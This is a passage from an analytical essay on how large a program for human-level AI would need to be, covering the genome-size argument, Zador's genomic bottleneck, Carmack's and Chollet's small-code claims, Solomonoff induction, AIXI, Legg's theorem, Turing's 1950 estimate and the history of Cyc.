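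One of Myers's examples was the protein RHEB, a chain of only 184 amino acids, which he thought Kurzweil would reduce to about 12 bytes of code. But RHEB helps regulate how cells multiply, and biologists discovered this through experiments on the proteins it interacts with, not by reading its sequence. He argued that nobody could simulate a brain without knowing in complete detail how RHEB and all the other proteins work.

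The 12-byte estimate is unfair to Kurzweil. Myers seems to have allowed one byte for each amino acid and divided by sixteen, Kurzweil's overall compression ratio. Compression saves space on repeated sequences but hardly any on a gene like this one, which would keep most of its 138 bytes. The demand for complete detail also goes too far. A program that imitates the brain has to reproduce a protein's effect on the signals between neurons. If RHEB matters mainly while the brain is growing, a program that starts with a grown brain can leave it out.

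Kurzweil replied that Myers had misunderstood him. He had brought up the genome to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code, not to propose working out the brain from its DNA. He wrote that the information in the genome limits the information in the brain before the brain interacts with its environment. He added that the brain repeats its parts. The cerebellum, which helps control movement, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. He also corrected press reports that he expected the brain to be reverse-engineered within one decade, as he had said two.

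Myers also rejected the bound in his second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. He argued that if a seed of information starts a process, and later interactions keep adding information, the size of the seed does not limit the complexity of the result. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and concludes that operating systems and computer games must be simple. Even a perfect emulation of the processor would not include a game such as *Halo: Reach*.

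Myers's principle is right, but it applies only to information from outside. A process that only follows its own rules can produce something that looks far more complicated than its seed without adding to the description length, as the program for pi does. *Halo* does add to it, because programmers wrote the game and someone has to install it. The counterpart in a brain is whatever a person learns, which Kurzweil had explicitly excluded.

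Myers also pointed out that each pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, differs from every other, and that the genome does not specify the differences. Some of them are presumably accidents of growth. An exact description of one brain would need extra bits to record those accidents, but a program could use random numbers instead. Identical twins have the same genome but differently wired brains, and both can think.

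In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, the neurologist Steven Novella (2010) mostly sided with Myers but thought Myers was too harsh. He thought Kurzweil had a legitimate point about accelerating technology, and he agreed that nobody was proposing to derive the brain's design from DNA. He mainly objected that no brain exists before it interacts with the environment. The visual cortex needs visual input to develop, binocular vision needs input from both eyes, and the language areas need exposure to spoken language. He also denied that the brain's modules simply repeat, because each has its own meaningful pattern of connections to the rest of the brain and the body.

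The biology is not in dispute, but it weakens Kurzweil's argument less than Novella supposed. A child's visual cortex needs visual input to develop, but almost any ordinary input will do, whether the child lives in a fishing village or a city apartment, and a machine could get such input from a camera. Any meaningful pattern in a module's connections must come from the genome, the chemistry that acts on it, or experience, so a bound that includes all three will cover that pattern.

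### The bound as an inequality

Let K be the length of the shortest program that behaves as some competent adult would. Then, apart from a few bits to join the parts together,

K ≤ G + M + L.

G is the information in the genome, M is the length of a program for the machinery that reads it, and L is the information the person takes in by learning. The proof is to write a program that contains a genome, rules for how an egg with that genome develops, and a record of the experience the growing brain receives. Running this program produces an adult, so the shortest program that produces one cannot be longer than this.

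The inequality gives only an upper limit. The shortest program might be a thousand times shorter, because nothing pushed evolution to keep the genome short and much of the genome is for building other parts of the body, such as kidneys and skin. Genome size is also a crude guide to how complicated an animal is. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) points out that the marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human. An upper limit on length also doesn't help anyone find the right million lines.

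Estimates of G range from about 40 megabytes to about 600, depending on whether they count only constrained letters. Kurzweil left out M. Myers rightly criticized the omission but did not estimate the size of M.

M may be small if we measure only its length. The genome already encodes the parts of the cell's own machinery, such as the ribosomes that assemble proteins, so we don't count them again. The same applies to the mother's body, which also grew from a human genome. That leaves the laws of physics and the starting state of the egg. The equations that govern ordinary chemistry fit on a page or two. The egg is harder to estimate because nobody has a full inventory of it, but a list of 100,000 kinds of molecule, with 100 bytes for the amount and location of each, would take up 10 megabytes.

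Such a program would be too slow to be useful. A newborn baby has more than 10²⁶ atoms. Simulations of molecules usually advance about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) at a time, and nine months contain about 2 × 10²² femtoseconds. Even if each atom needed just one operation per step, a computer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would take more than 10²³ years to simulate development from egg to birth.

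To finish in a reasonable time, a program has to replace the atoms with something coarser, such as rules for how cells divide and which neurons connect. Biologists know only some of those rules, and the size of the genome doesn't limit how long they are. For example, a protein's folded shape follows in principle from its sequence and a page of physics. But AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that made fast and accurate predictions of protein shapes possible in 2020, uses roughly 90 million weights. At four bytes each, they take up several times as much space as the constrained part of the genome. Myers also asked for far more than shape predictions, namely an account of everything each protein does.

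This is a serious gap in Kurzweil's argument if "a million lines" means code that will run on a real computer. His best answer is that builders need only a system with the abilities of the adult brain, so they don't have to imitate its development. Most of what happens inside a cell keeps the cell alive and has little to do with computing. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about how brains work and does not follow from the size of the genome.

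### The genomic bottleneck

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, uses the same limit on the genome to draw conclusions about the brain's wiring. The brain has 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Recording where one connection goes means identifying one neuron among 10¹¹, which takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so recording all of them takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes. The genome has 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is too small by a factor of about 600,000, even if it did nothing except specify connections.

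Simpler animals don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one entry for each possible pair needs only about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome has about 200 million bits, so it could hold the whole table. But Zador argues that a mammal's genome can hold only rules for wiring, a restriction he calls the genomic bottleneck. A very short rule can describe a huge network. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" produces a regular grid of any size.

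Zador doubts that learning supplies everything the genome leaves out, because many animals are competent almost from birth. Colts walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by the other species still digs like its biological parents. If so much behaviour is innate, the rules in the genome must produce circuits that already do something useful. Zador therefore attributes more of the brain's abilities to the genome than Myers or Novella would, but he still estimates the genome's capacity at no more than about a gigabyte.

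Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a short set of rules can specify a network that works without training. They gave every neuron in an ordinary neural network a binary label. A second, much smaller network served as the genome. It took the labels of two neurons as input and output the strength of the connection between them. The team trained the large network on its task for a few steps, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. They then restarted the large network from the small one's approximation of those weights and repeated the cycle.

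On handwritten digits, the large network had about 600,000 weights and reached 98 percent accuracy after normal training. A "genome" of about 2,000 weights, 322 times smaller, could generate a version that scored 94 percent with no further training. A genome more than a thousand times smaller than the network still gave 79 percent, where guessing gives 10. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to chance, so the arrangement of the weights mattered, not just their distribution. On a second task, sorting small colour photographs into ten categories such as cats and cars, a 92-fold compression gave 76 percent before training, against 89 percent for a fully trained network.

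These results make it more credible that a small genome can specify a capable brain, and they are also a reason not to treat the number of weights in a network as its description length. But 322 is far from 600,000, and handwritten digits are an easy test. A plain linear classifier with fewer than 8,000 weights gets about 92 percent of them right, so most of the 600,000 weights were unnecessary. The compressed networks also started ahead of the others but learned no faster once training began. When Shuvaev and colleagues moved the digit network to pictures of clothing, it learned slightly more slowly than a network that started from random weights. They had more success moving the first layers of the photograph network to pictures of house numbers. Brains are useful because they can learn things that evolution never prepared them for, and the experiments only slightly support the idea that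 a bottleneck helps with that.

### How much a person learns

The size of L depends heavily on what counts as learning. Landauer's work on memory implies somewhat more than 10⁹ bits in a lifetime, which makes L at least 125 megabytes. This lower bound is larger than the constrained part of the genome but smaller than the whole genome.

In 2019, Frank Mollica and Steven Piantadosi roughly estimated that a person has to learn about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes, to know English. Over eighteen years, that is about 1,900 bits a day. Some 12 million of those bits are for the meanings of about 40,000 words, at 300 bits a word. Syntax takes only about 700 bits, but that figure covers only the choice among sentence structures the learner can already represent. It leaves out whatever innate machinery makes those structures available.

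Both estimates cover knowledge that people can express or recognize. They leave out the adjustments Novella had in mind, such as the tuning of the visual cortex to what the eyes see, or the changes that let someone ride a bicycle after practice. These adjustments are changes to synapses. If every connection in the brain carried independent information from experience, L would approach Zador's 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. To take in that much by the age of twenty, a person would have to retain about six million bits every second, some three million times the two bits per second Landauer found. The senses may deliver that much, but nobody has shown that people retain anything like it, and animals that walk within hours of birth have had no time to take it in.

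The uncertainty about L matters less for the size of the code than for the storage the finished machine needs. A learning program's code has to cover only what G and M cover, and it can acquire the rest later as data. Storing a complete adult mind, ready to run, would mean including L as well, and might take anything from a memory card to a room full of disks.

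## Arguments that the core program is small

Some people expect the code for strong AI to be much shorter than the genome would allow. They expect a learning program built on a few good ideas, which would get nearly everything else from training. The programmer John Carmack and the AI researchers François Chollet and Steven Byrnes all hold some version of this view. Each of them leaves something out when counting lines of code, so a low count means little unless the reader knows what was left out.

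### A program one person could write

Carmack was the lead programmer of the computer games *Doom* and *Quake* and later the chief technology officer of Oculus, a virtual-reality company. In 2022 he explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*John Carmack*) why he had recently chosen AI over nuclear power as his next project. He thought a cheap reactor would need a decent-sized team and some politics, while the code for AGI would probably be "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions of lines of code". One person could conceivably write that much, but not a new web browser or operating system. A program of 50,000 lines takes up 1.25 megabytes, a twentieth of what Kurzweil allowed.

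Carmack inferred this from a decade of progress in machine learning, which suggested to him that the missing pieces were fairly simple. He bet that fewer than six key insights were missing, each short enough to write on the back of an envelope. He admitted that nobody knew what they were, but he suspected that early versions were already in old papers, whose ideas had failed in the 1990s because researchers could run only tiny networks. He thought the systems of 2022 fell short because they turned an input into an output and stopped, whereas a living being has a long-term memory, keeps learning all its life and isn't limited to one task.

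An idea that fits on an envelope may take only twenty lines to program. Most of Carmack's tens of thousands of lines would then be ordinary supporting code that loads data, saves results and keeps many processors busy.

Carmack's figure covers only the learner. He expected it to need many GPUs (the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI) and data that everyone can already access. Running one human-level system might take thousands of GPUs and cost $1,000 an hour at first. He expected the first convincing version to resemble a toddler with learning disabilities, which "an army of engineers", cognitive scientists and specialists in child development would teach. He wanted it to learn in a simulated world because physical robots break and can't run faster than real time. Somebody would have to write that world too, so one person might write the learner but is unlikely to complete the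 whole project alone.

The figure also omits the software that the learner would run on. Clark (2022) passed Carmack's remark on to a mailing list in *The code for AGI will be simple*. Another member, Telmo Menezes, partly agreed, but pointed out that a few lines of modern Python draw on decades of other programmers' work, and asked how many lines there were in the Linux kernel. Carmack's experience supports this point. He told Fridman that a loop in plain Python can run thousands of times, perhaps a million times, slower than the same arithmetic on a GPU, so he has to use C++ libraries for the heavy computation.

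Those libraries already exist, so they aren't part of the work that remains. They would also add little to the description length. They are long largely because they make operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers fast on many kinds of chip. If speed doesn't matter, that multiplication takes about five lines.

### The shortest model of the data

Chollet's number is smaller still. He wrote Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks, and devised the ARC puzzles, which test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. He now runs the research lab Ndea. In March 2026 he discussed the number on a podcast from the investment firm Y Combinator. Y Combinator's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* lists a chapter titled "Could AGI Fit in 10,000 Lines of Code?" According to a machine-written summary, Summify's *François Chollet*, he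 said it might, and imagined a codebase of under 10,000 lines that operates on a large store of knowledge.

Ndea is trying to replace the way neural networks learn. Instead of nudging weights until the outputs fit the data, Chollet wants a machine to find a short formula or program that explains the data. His guide is the minimum description length principle, which is to choose the model M that makes

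L(M) + L(D | M)

as small as possible. L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to write down the data D for someone who already has the model.

Suppose a student drops a ball from a thousand different heights, times each fall and records each distance in 20 bits, for a total of 20,000 bits. The rule d = 4.9t² might take 100 bits to write. If recording the measurement errors takes another 5 bits per fall, the total is 5,100 bits. A small neural network with 500 weights of 16 bits each could fit the falls equally well, but it would take 13,000 bits, 8,000 for the weights and 5,000 for the errors. The network may well also fail on falls longer than any the student timed, where the rule still holds.

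The hard part is finding the rule. If the learner changes 4.9 to 4.8, every prediction moves a little and it can tell whether the change helped. But if it changes a plus sign to a multiplication sign, the predictions jump, and the size of the jump is little help in choosing what to try next. Chollet intends to replace small numerical adjustments with a method he calls "symbolic descent".

The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes a plan Chollet presented in an earlier talk. A neural network extracts reusable pieces of program from huge datasets and stores them in a library. For each new problem, the network suggests promising pieces, a search procedure assembles them into a program, and any useful new piece goes into the library. There are 10³⁰ ways to string together ten pieces from a library of 1,000, but fewer than ten million if the network can narrow the choice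 to five at each step. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) applies a similar idea to a smaller problem, using a language model to write short programs that reproduce an agent's past actions.

Chollet's 10,000 lines do not include the store of knowledge, and probably not the weights of the network that guides the search. The code would take up only 250 kilobytes. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that a person must learn 1.5 megabytes of information to know English, which is already six times as much, so nearly all of the finished system would be in the part that Chollet doesn't count.

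He gives his approach only about a 10 to 15 percent chance of success, according to Summify. That is the chance that the lab will find the program, and he could be right that a short one exists even if he never finds it. He appears to expect a short one by analogy with science, where a few principles explain many facts. The analogy works well for physics but less well for biology, and Aaronson and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about which of these intelligence resembles.

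Chollet also argued that making neural networks bigger would not produce flexible intelligence. In the talk that The Decoder covered, he said that GPT-4.5, a very large language model, solved only about 10 percent of the original ARC puzzles, while people solved over 95 percent. He added that a specialized version of OpenAI's o3 model had matched people on these puzzles, and he credited methods that let a system adapt to each new problem as it works, rather than greater size. But o3 is a neural network, so its success weakens the case for replacing neural networks. This does not affect his claim about length, because the code that trains a neural network can also be short.

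### One algorithm across the cortex

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) thinks there is a fairly simple, undiscovered core of intelligence that is far more powerful than today's language models. He cites the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as evidence that such a thing is possible. He regards the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings, and he calls it "basically the secret sauce of human intelligence".

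Like Kurzweil, Byrnes notes that the cortex repeats its parts, and he counts about 100 million units with about six layers of cells each. He also points out that people invented farming, science, computers and rockets with the same brain design. Our ancestors on the African savannah had no use for rockets, so a rocketry program cannot have evolved in the genome. He adds that the whole algorithm has to fit in a rather small genome and that little evolution separates us from chimpanzees.

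The point about the genome is the weakest of these, since the genome has room for millions of lines. The comparison with chimpanzees suggests only that the last step was short, and the program for everything a chimpanzee can do might still be very long. The history of invention is better evidence, but it supports the claim that the program learns more than the claim that it is short. No single brain invented the rocket, and every rocket engineer spent about twenty years learning what earlier generations had worked out. Only the uniformity of the cortex bears directly on length, and Novella disputed that uniformity in his reply to Kurzweil, arguing that each module has its own meaningful connections.

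Byrnes does not estimate the number of lines of code. He writes that a correct and complete theory of the cortex could be turned into a simulation that does everything the cortex does. No existing theory meets that standard, so nobody can count the lines yet. He guesses that a single consumer graphics card might be enough both to train a human-level system and to run it. Carmack also thinks the code is short, but he expected to need thousands of cards.

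Like Carmack, Byrnes leaves out what the system learns. Counting only the learning algorithm also leaves out the training signals, the measures of success or failure that drive learning. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* distinguishes these signals from a network's architecture and learning rule, and proposes that evolution built many highly specific ones to train different parts of the cortex. A newborn's interest in faces may be one of them. The signals could take more code than the algorithm itself, though not necessarily a lot. A thousand signals at twenty lines each would come to 20,000 lines, still within Carmack's range.

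### Prediction with every possible program

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff showed in the 1960s that a learning program can, in theory, be both completely general and very short. His learner sees a sequence of zeros and ones and predicts the next digit. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universal if it converges to correct predictions on every computable pattern. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), computable patterns cover essentially any natural environment anyone can conceive of, provided a computer can carry out any precise procedure.

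Imagine writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program p with a length of ℓ(p) bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)). Solomonoff's probability for a string x is the chance that such a random program prints something that begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The probability that a 1 comes next is then M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end. Suppose the sequence so far is 0101…01, and two programs fit it. A 50-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 70-bit program repeats it up to this point and then prints only ones. The shorter program gets 2²⁰ times the weight of the longer one, so the odds are about a million to one that the next bit is 0.

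The method learns quickly. If a program of k bits generates the true sequence, that program alone contributes 2⁻ᵏ to M(x), so the probability the predictor assigns to the whole sequence never falls below 2⁻ᵏ, however long x becomes. Each time the predictor gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, the probability of the whole sequence at least halves. This can happen at most k times, or 1,000 times for a 1,000-bit program. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* notes that a similar limit applies to the expected error when the source is partly random.

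No computer can calculate M exactly. Some programs run for a billion years before printing their next bit and others never print it, and Turing proved that no general procedure can distinguish the two. A computer can estimate M(x) by running more programs for longer, and the estimate rises towards the true value, but there is no general way to calculate how large the remaining error is.

### AIXI, an agent in one line

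An intelligent machine has to act as well as predict. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, extended Solomonoff's method from predicting to choosing actions, and he later named the resulting agent AIXI. In Hutter (2003), *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime.

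If the agent knew the environment, it would only have to compare every possible way of behaving and choose the best. AIXI doesn't know the environment, so it averages over every program that the environment might be:

p* = arg maxₚ Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) V(p, q).

Here q runs over all the programs that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards received so far, given the actions the agent took. V(p, q) is the total future reward if the agent follows the policy p and q is the true environment. "Arg max" means "the p that makes what follows largest". AIXI takes the first action of this policy, observes the result, discards the programs that predicted something else and calculates again.

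For example, suppose two programs fit an agent's experience. One is 100 bits long, and in it a red button gives a reward of 1 and a blue button gives nothing. The other is 103 bits long, and in it red gives nothing and blue gives 10. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the expected reward is 8/9 for red and 10/9 for blue. AIXI presses blue, although it assigns a probability of 8/9 to getting nothing from it.

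Hutter claims there are strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, and he suggests viewing it as a definition of the AI problem. He observes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess easy but wouldn't by itself give us a robot that could survive in nature, because nobody has specified that task precisely. AIXI's formula is a proposed way to specify it, though the reward still has to come from outside. A short definition doesn't guarantee a short solution that runs on a real computer.

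AIXI is uncomputable because Solomonoff's method is. Hutter therefore described a bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only agents at most l bits long that take at most t steps for each action. Each agent proposes an action and estimates the reward it will get. AIXItl admits only agents with a proof that they never overestimate their reward, and it takes the action proposed by the agent with the highest estimate. Hutter shows that AIXItl does at least as well, in this provable sense, as any agent within those limits.

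The computing time for each action is on the order of t × 2ˡ. If l is 300 bits, about a line and a half of ordinary code, 2ˡ is 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Ten thousand lines come to two million bits, and 2ˡ then has about 600,000 digits.

AIXItl's code would be short, since it needs little more than an interpreter, a proof checker and a loop. If some larger program could do whatever people can do, and could prove its ratings, AIXItl could roughly match it, given the same experience and an enormous amount of time. So a short program for strong AI is plausible if running time doesn't matter. Carmack, Chollet and Byrnes make the much stronger claim that a short program would also be fast enough to use.

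### Legg's theorem

Between Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor and the limited ones in everyday use, there might be a predictor that is short, computable and nearly universal. Shane Legg, who had not yet co-founded DeepMind, proved that there isn't. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, defines a predictor as a program that takes any string of bits and always returns a guess at the next one. It learns to predict a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, and it may have as much time, memory and data as it likes. K(p) is the description length of the predictor p, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on p or n. The theorem is:

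If p learns to predict every sequence whose description length is at most n, then K(p) > n − c.

For any given predictor, the proof constructs an infinite sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. Each bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier bits. If a predictor starts by guessing 0 and then always repeats the last bit it saw, the sequence is 101010…, which is easy for a person to predict.

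A program that prints the defeating sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for flipping its guesses, so the sequence's description length is at most K(p) + c. But p never learns this sequence. If p learns every sequence with a description length of up to n, this one's description length must be greater than n, so K(p) + c > n. Random guessing doesn't help either, because a similar program can always write the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, so the predictor does no better than a coin toss.

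Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and predicts using one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some of these programs stall forever, so the predictor needs a way to determine when to stop waiting for them. It uses a built-in number, the count of programs that never stall, which takes about n bits to write. Nearly all of the predictor's length is this number, and the rest is a short loop, so a predictor that is long in Legg's sense need not be a large piece of engineering.

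### Does the theorem refute the small core?

Legg's result would show that strong AI needs a large program if strong AI had to learn every sequence up to some high level of complexity, but people can't do that. A standard cipher with a 128-bit key can turn an endless string of zeros into a sequence that looks random. A program of a few hundred lines can print this sequence, but nobody could learn to predict it in a lifetime. Legg's construction also works against people, if a computer can simulate them. A program that contained a simulation of you could print the opposite of each of your guesses, even those you made after realizing what it was doing.

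The theorem also depends on sequences that take an extremely large number of steps to compute. Legg describes one small, fixed predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce. For the hundredth bit, that allows about 10³⁰ steps, which would take 40,000 years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. Almost every sequence that a learner will meet in the real world belongs to that class.

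But that small predictor is too slow to be practical, because it tries every program of up to n bits and runs each for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. The difficulty returns if the predictor must also be fast. If a predictor takes one second per guess, computing the sequence that defeats it takes barely more than one second per bit, and Legg notes that his result carries over to measures of complexity that include computing time. A short, fast learner must therefore fail on some patterns that short, fast programs can produce. The theorem doesn't establish whether those patterns matter in practice.

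So a short, practical program for strong AI can exist only if it suits the kinds of pattern our world contains. Its designers, or evolution, have to supply that fit, and each piece of it may take more code and another discovery. The theorem does not settle whether the fit takes six envelopes or a million lines of code. The fit also doesn't have to be in the codebase. K(p) counts everything the predictor starts with, including trained weights and stored knowledge, so Chollet's 10,000 lines could belong to a system with an enormous description length, most of which came from data.

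Legg also concluded that, for n above some limit, no consistent set of axioms can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to length n. If such proofs existed, a short program could search all possible proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. The search program and the number n would be a short description of that predictor, which contradicts the theorem. Legg put the limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and machine, or about five lines of code, and expected work on very general predictors to become mainly experimental. He extended the results to agents that learn from rewards and wrote that people could not use mathematics to discover extremely powerful ones. This goes a little far, since someone could still derive a good algorithm mathematically and test it without any guarantee that it learns everything up to a given complexity.

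## Arguments that strong AI is a very large engineering job

A learning program needs little code if it can learn everything else from experience. Otherwise, programmers have to write the rest. In 1950, Alan Turing estimated how much work that would take for a machine that could pass as a person in typed conversation.

### Turing's sixty programmers

Estimates of the brain's storage capacity at the time ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing (1950) leaned towards the low end and supposed that most of the space held visual impressions. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ digits to do well at the imitation game (now called the Turing test), at any rate against a blind opponent. By his reckoning, the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* held twice as much. He was producing about a thousand digits of program a day himself, so the job would take

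10⁹ digits ÷ 1,000 digits a day = 1,000,000 working days.

Turing thought that about sixty people, working steadily for fifty years, could write the program. That is 3,000 person-years of 333 working days each. At 250 working days a year, the job would need eighty people. The fifty years ran to the end of the century, when he expected machines to play the imitation game well.

At 25 bytes a line, a billion bits (125 megabytes) is five million lines of code, and Turing's thousand binary digits a day is only five lines. Anyone can type faster than that, so his rate must have included the time he spent working out what to write. It did not allow for discarded work, since he added the condition "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

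Turing wanted a quicker method than programming an adult mind directly. He wrote that an adult's mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so a programmer could write only the child's mind and then educate it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, and hoped there was little enough mechanism to program easily. He didn't expect the first child machine to be good, so the experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. He likened this process to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to fix it.

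The knowledge still has to get into the machine. Turing noted that a teacher who communicates only through rewards and punishments can convey at most one bit with each. At one a second, day and night, conveying 10⁹ bits would take 32 years. He therefore wanted the machine to accept instructions in a symbolic language as well.

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He had taught one child machine a few things, but he considered the teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. Zador's examples of colts and spiders, which are competent almost from birth, suggest that animal brains have a good deal built in. Turing also left open how much a programmer should build into the child machine. It could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logical inference, in which case definitions and propositions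 would take up most of its memory. In 1984 a group in Texas began entering such definitions and propositions into a computer by hand.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, who led the group, had already written two programs that made discoveries for a while and then stopped. His Automated Mathematician of 1976 started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones, and it got as far as prime numbers. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb. With a lot of help from Lenat, it designed the fleet that won a 1981 tournament in a game of space battles. After EURISKO also stopped making discoveries, Lenat concluded that people keep having ideas because they can draw analogies from an enormous amount of common sense, and that somebody would have to write it all down.

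The project, called Cyc, began at a research consortium in Austin. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) named two limits on large software. It fails on problems its builders did not foresee, and it takes a great deal of labour. If Cyc supplied common sense to other programs, their builders would have less to foresee and would not each have to repeat the work of supplying it.

Lenat's *CYC* (1995) gives examples of the facts his staff wrote down. People eat only while they are awake. Someone's nose is normally in plain view, but their heart isn't. Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave such facts out because every reader knows them, yet a computer may need them to understand a plain sentence. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence," "they" refers to the police, but if "feared" is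 changed to "advocated," it refers to the demonstrators.

Lenat believed that statistics about words could not settle such cases. A program needs knowledge to understand text, but it can't collect much knowledge until it understands text. He proposed to solve this by writing in a million axioms by hand, after which the program would learn the rest by reading.

The staff wrote each entry in a formal logical language. An entry holds only by default and only in a stated context. For example, an entry that people can see each other's noses but not each other's hearts has exceptions in surgery and in the dark. Cyc's inference programs answer questions by chaining entries together. For instance, a personnel table might list an employee as born in 1965 and hired in 1960. Cyc might have one entry that people do nothing before they are born and another that taking a job is something people do. Together,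 these entries contradict the table. Lenat described a working prototype that could catch such errors.

Deciding how to write an entry was often harder than writing it. Cyc's staff treated the giving in "John gave Mary a book" as an event, so that they could attach further facts to it, such as "last August" or "in the library". A simple relation between John, Mary and the book would have had no place for those facts. The staff also had to keep inference fast as the number of entries grew. Cyc eventually had more than 1,100 specialised inference programs, and in 2010 the developers switched off the most general inference program because the system ran faster without it.

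Lenat first estimated that Cyc would take twenty years and tens of millions of dollars, and gave himself a 10 to 20 percent chance of success, according to a profile reposted in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*. In 1986 he estimated that it would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. The interviewer in WIRED's *CYC-O* reminded him that a million rules had once seemed enough to capture common sense. By 1991 he expected Cyc to begin readily learning by itself in 1994 or 1995, at about 10 million facts. In 1995 it had about a million axioms, after 100 person-years of work, and he had high hopes for the next ten years. In 2001 he was looking forward to 100 million assertions by 2007, about as many as a typical person knows.

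Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years, according to the essayist Yuxi Liu, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025). Lenat's 1986 estimate of the labour was therefore about right, but Cyc had more than a hundred times as many entries as he had expected, and the program that was meant to educate itself never appeared.

Picking out one concept among a million takes 20 bits, so an assertion that connects three concepts takes about 60 bits, and Cyc's 30 million assertions take 1.8 × 10⁹ bits. By this crude estimate, Cyc contains more information than Turing thought the imitation game needed, and more than Landauer estimated a person remembers from a lifetime. Lenat's staff produced it with two-thirds of the labour Turing allowed. Cyc still couldn't hold an open conversation, so its failure was probably not due to having too few bits.

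MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that a company was selling Cyc to banks and other customers. Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing after inferring that two people knew each other, because an organizational chart showed they had sat next to each other several years earlier. Lenat's staff had also used Cyc to help a hospital find patients for clinical studies. Both applications are useful, but builders of ordinary expert systems write rules like these for each customer. Nobody outside the company has shown that Cyc's common sense gave its customers anything more than such rules would, and Cyc has no record on public benchmarks.

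Liu concludes that the project failed. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) argues that machine learning finds correlations but not causes, needs a lot of data and can't explain its results. Cyc can list the entries behind each conclusion. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Douglas Lenat*, Lenat conceded that a small set of rules might cover 99 percent of driving, but he thought a driver needs common sense for the strange situations in the other 1 percent.

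In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is a sympathetic critic. He has spent his career arguing that AI needs both neural networks and explicit symbols, and he considered Lenat far ahead of him on symbols. In 2023 he and Lenat proposed that builders of language models should borrow from Cyc. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram never managed to use Cyc, but in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) he calls it "a magnificent experiment" that, in his view, showed the need to go beyond logic.

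These people mostly agree about what happened to Cyc but disagree about what it tested. The number of assertions it was said to need rose from 250,000 to 1 million, then 10 million, then 100 million, as the promised learning failed to begin at each stage. A defender can say that Cyc never reached 100 million, so nobody knows what would have happened there, but after that many revisions there is little reason to trust the figure.

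Lenat's reason for working by hand has held up less well. By 2020, language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, were resolving about nine in ten sentences like the one about the police, close to the human score. Their builders had written in no facts about demonstrators, so sufficiently rich statistics about words turned out to be enough. Cycorp's point about explanations still holds, since a language model's account of its own reasoning may not match how it reached the answer.

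### Content or architecture

Unlike Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson admired Cyc. In late 2008 the two argued for several weeks on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for, about whether one small team could build an AI that would quickly outgrow everyone else's. Much of the argument depended on what intelligence is made of. A mind's architecture is its general design for representing things, learning and reasoning. Its content is the particular things it knows and can do.

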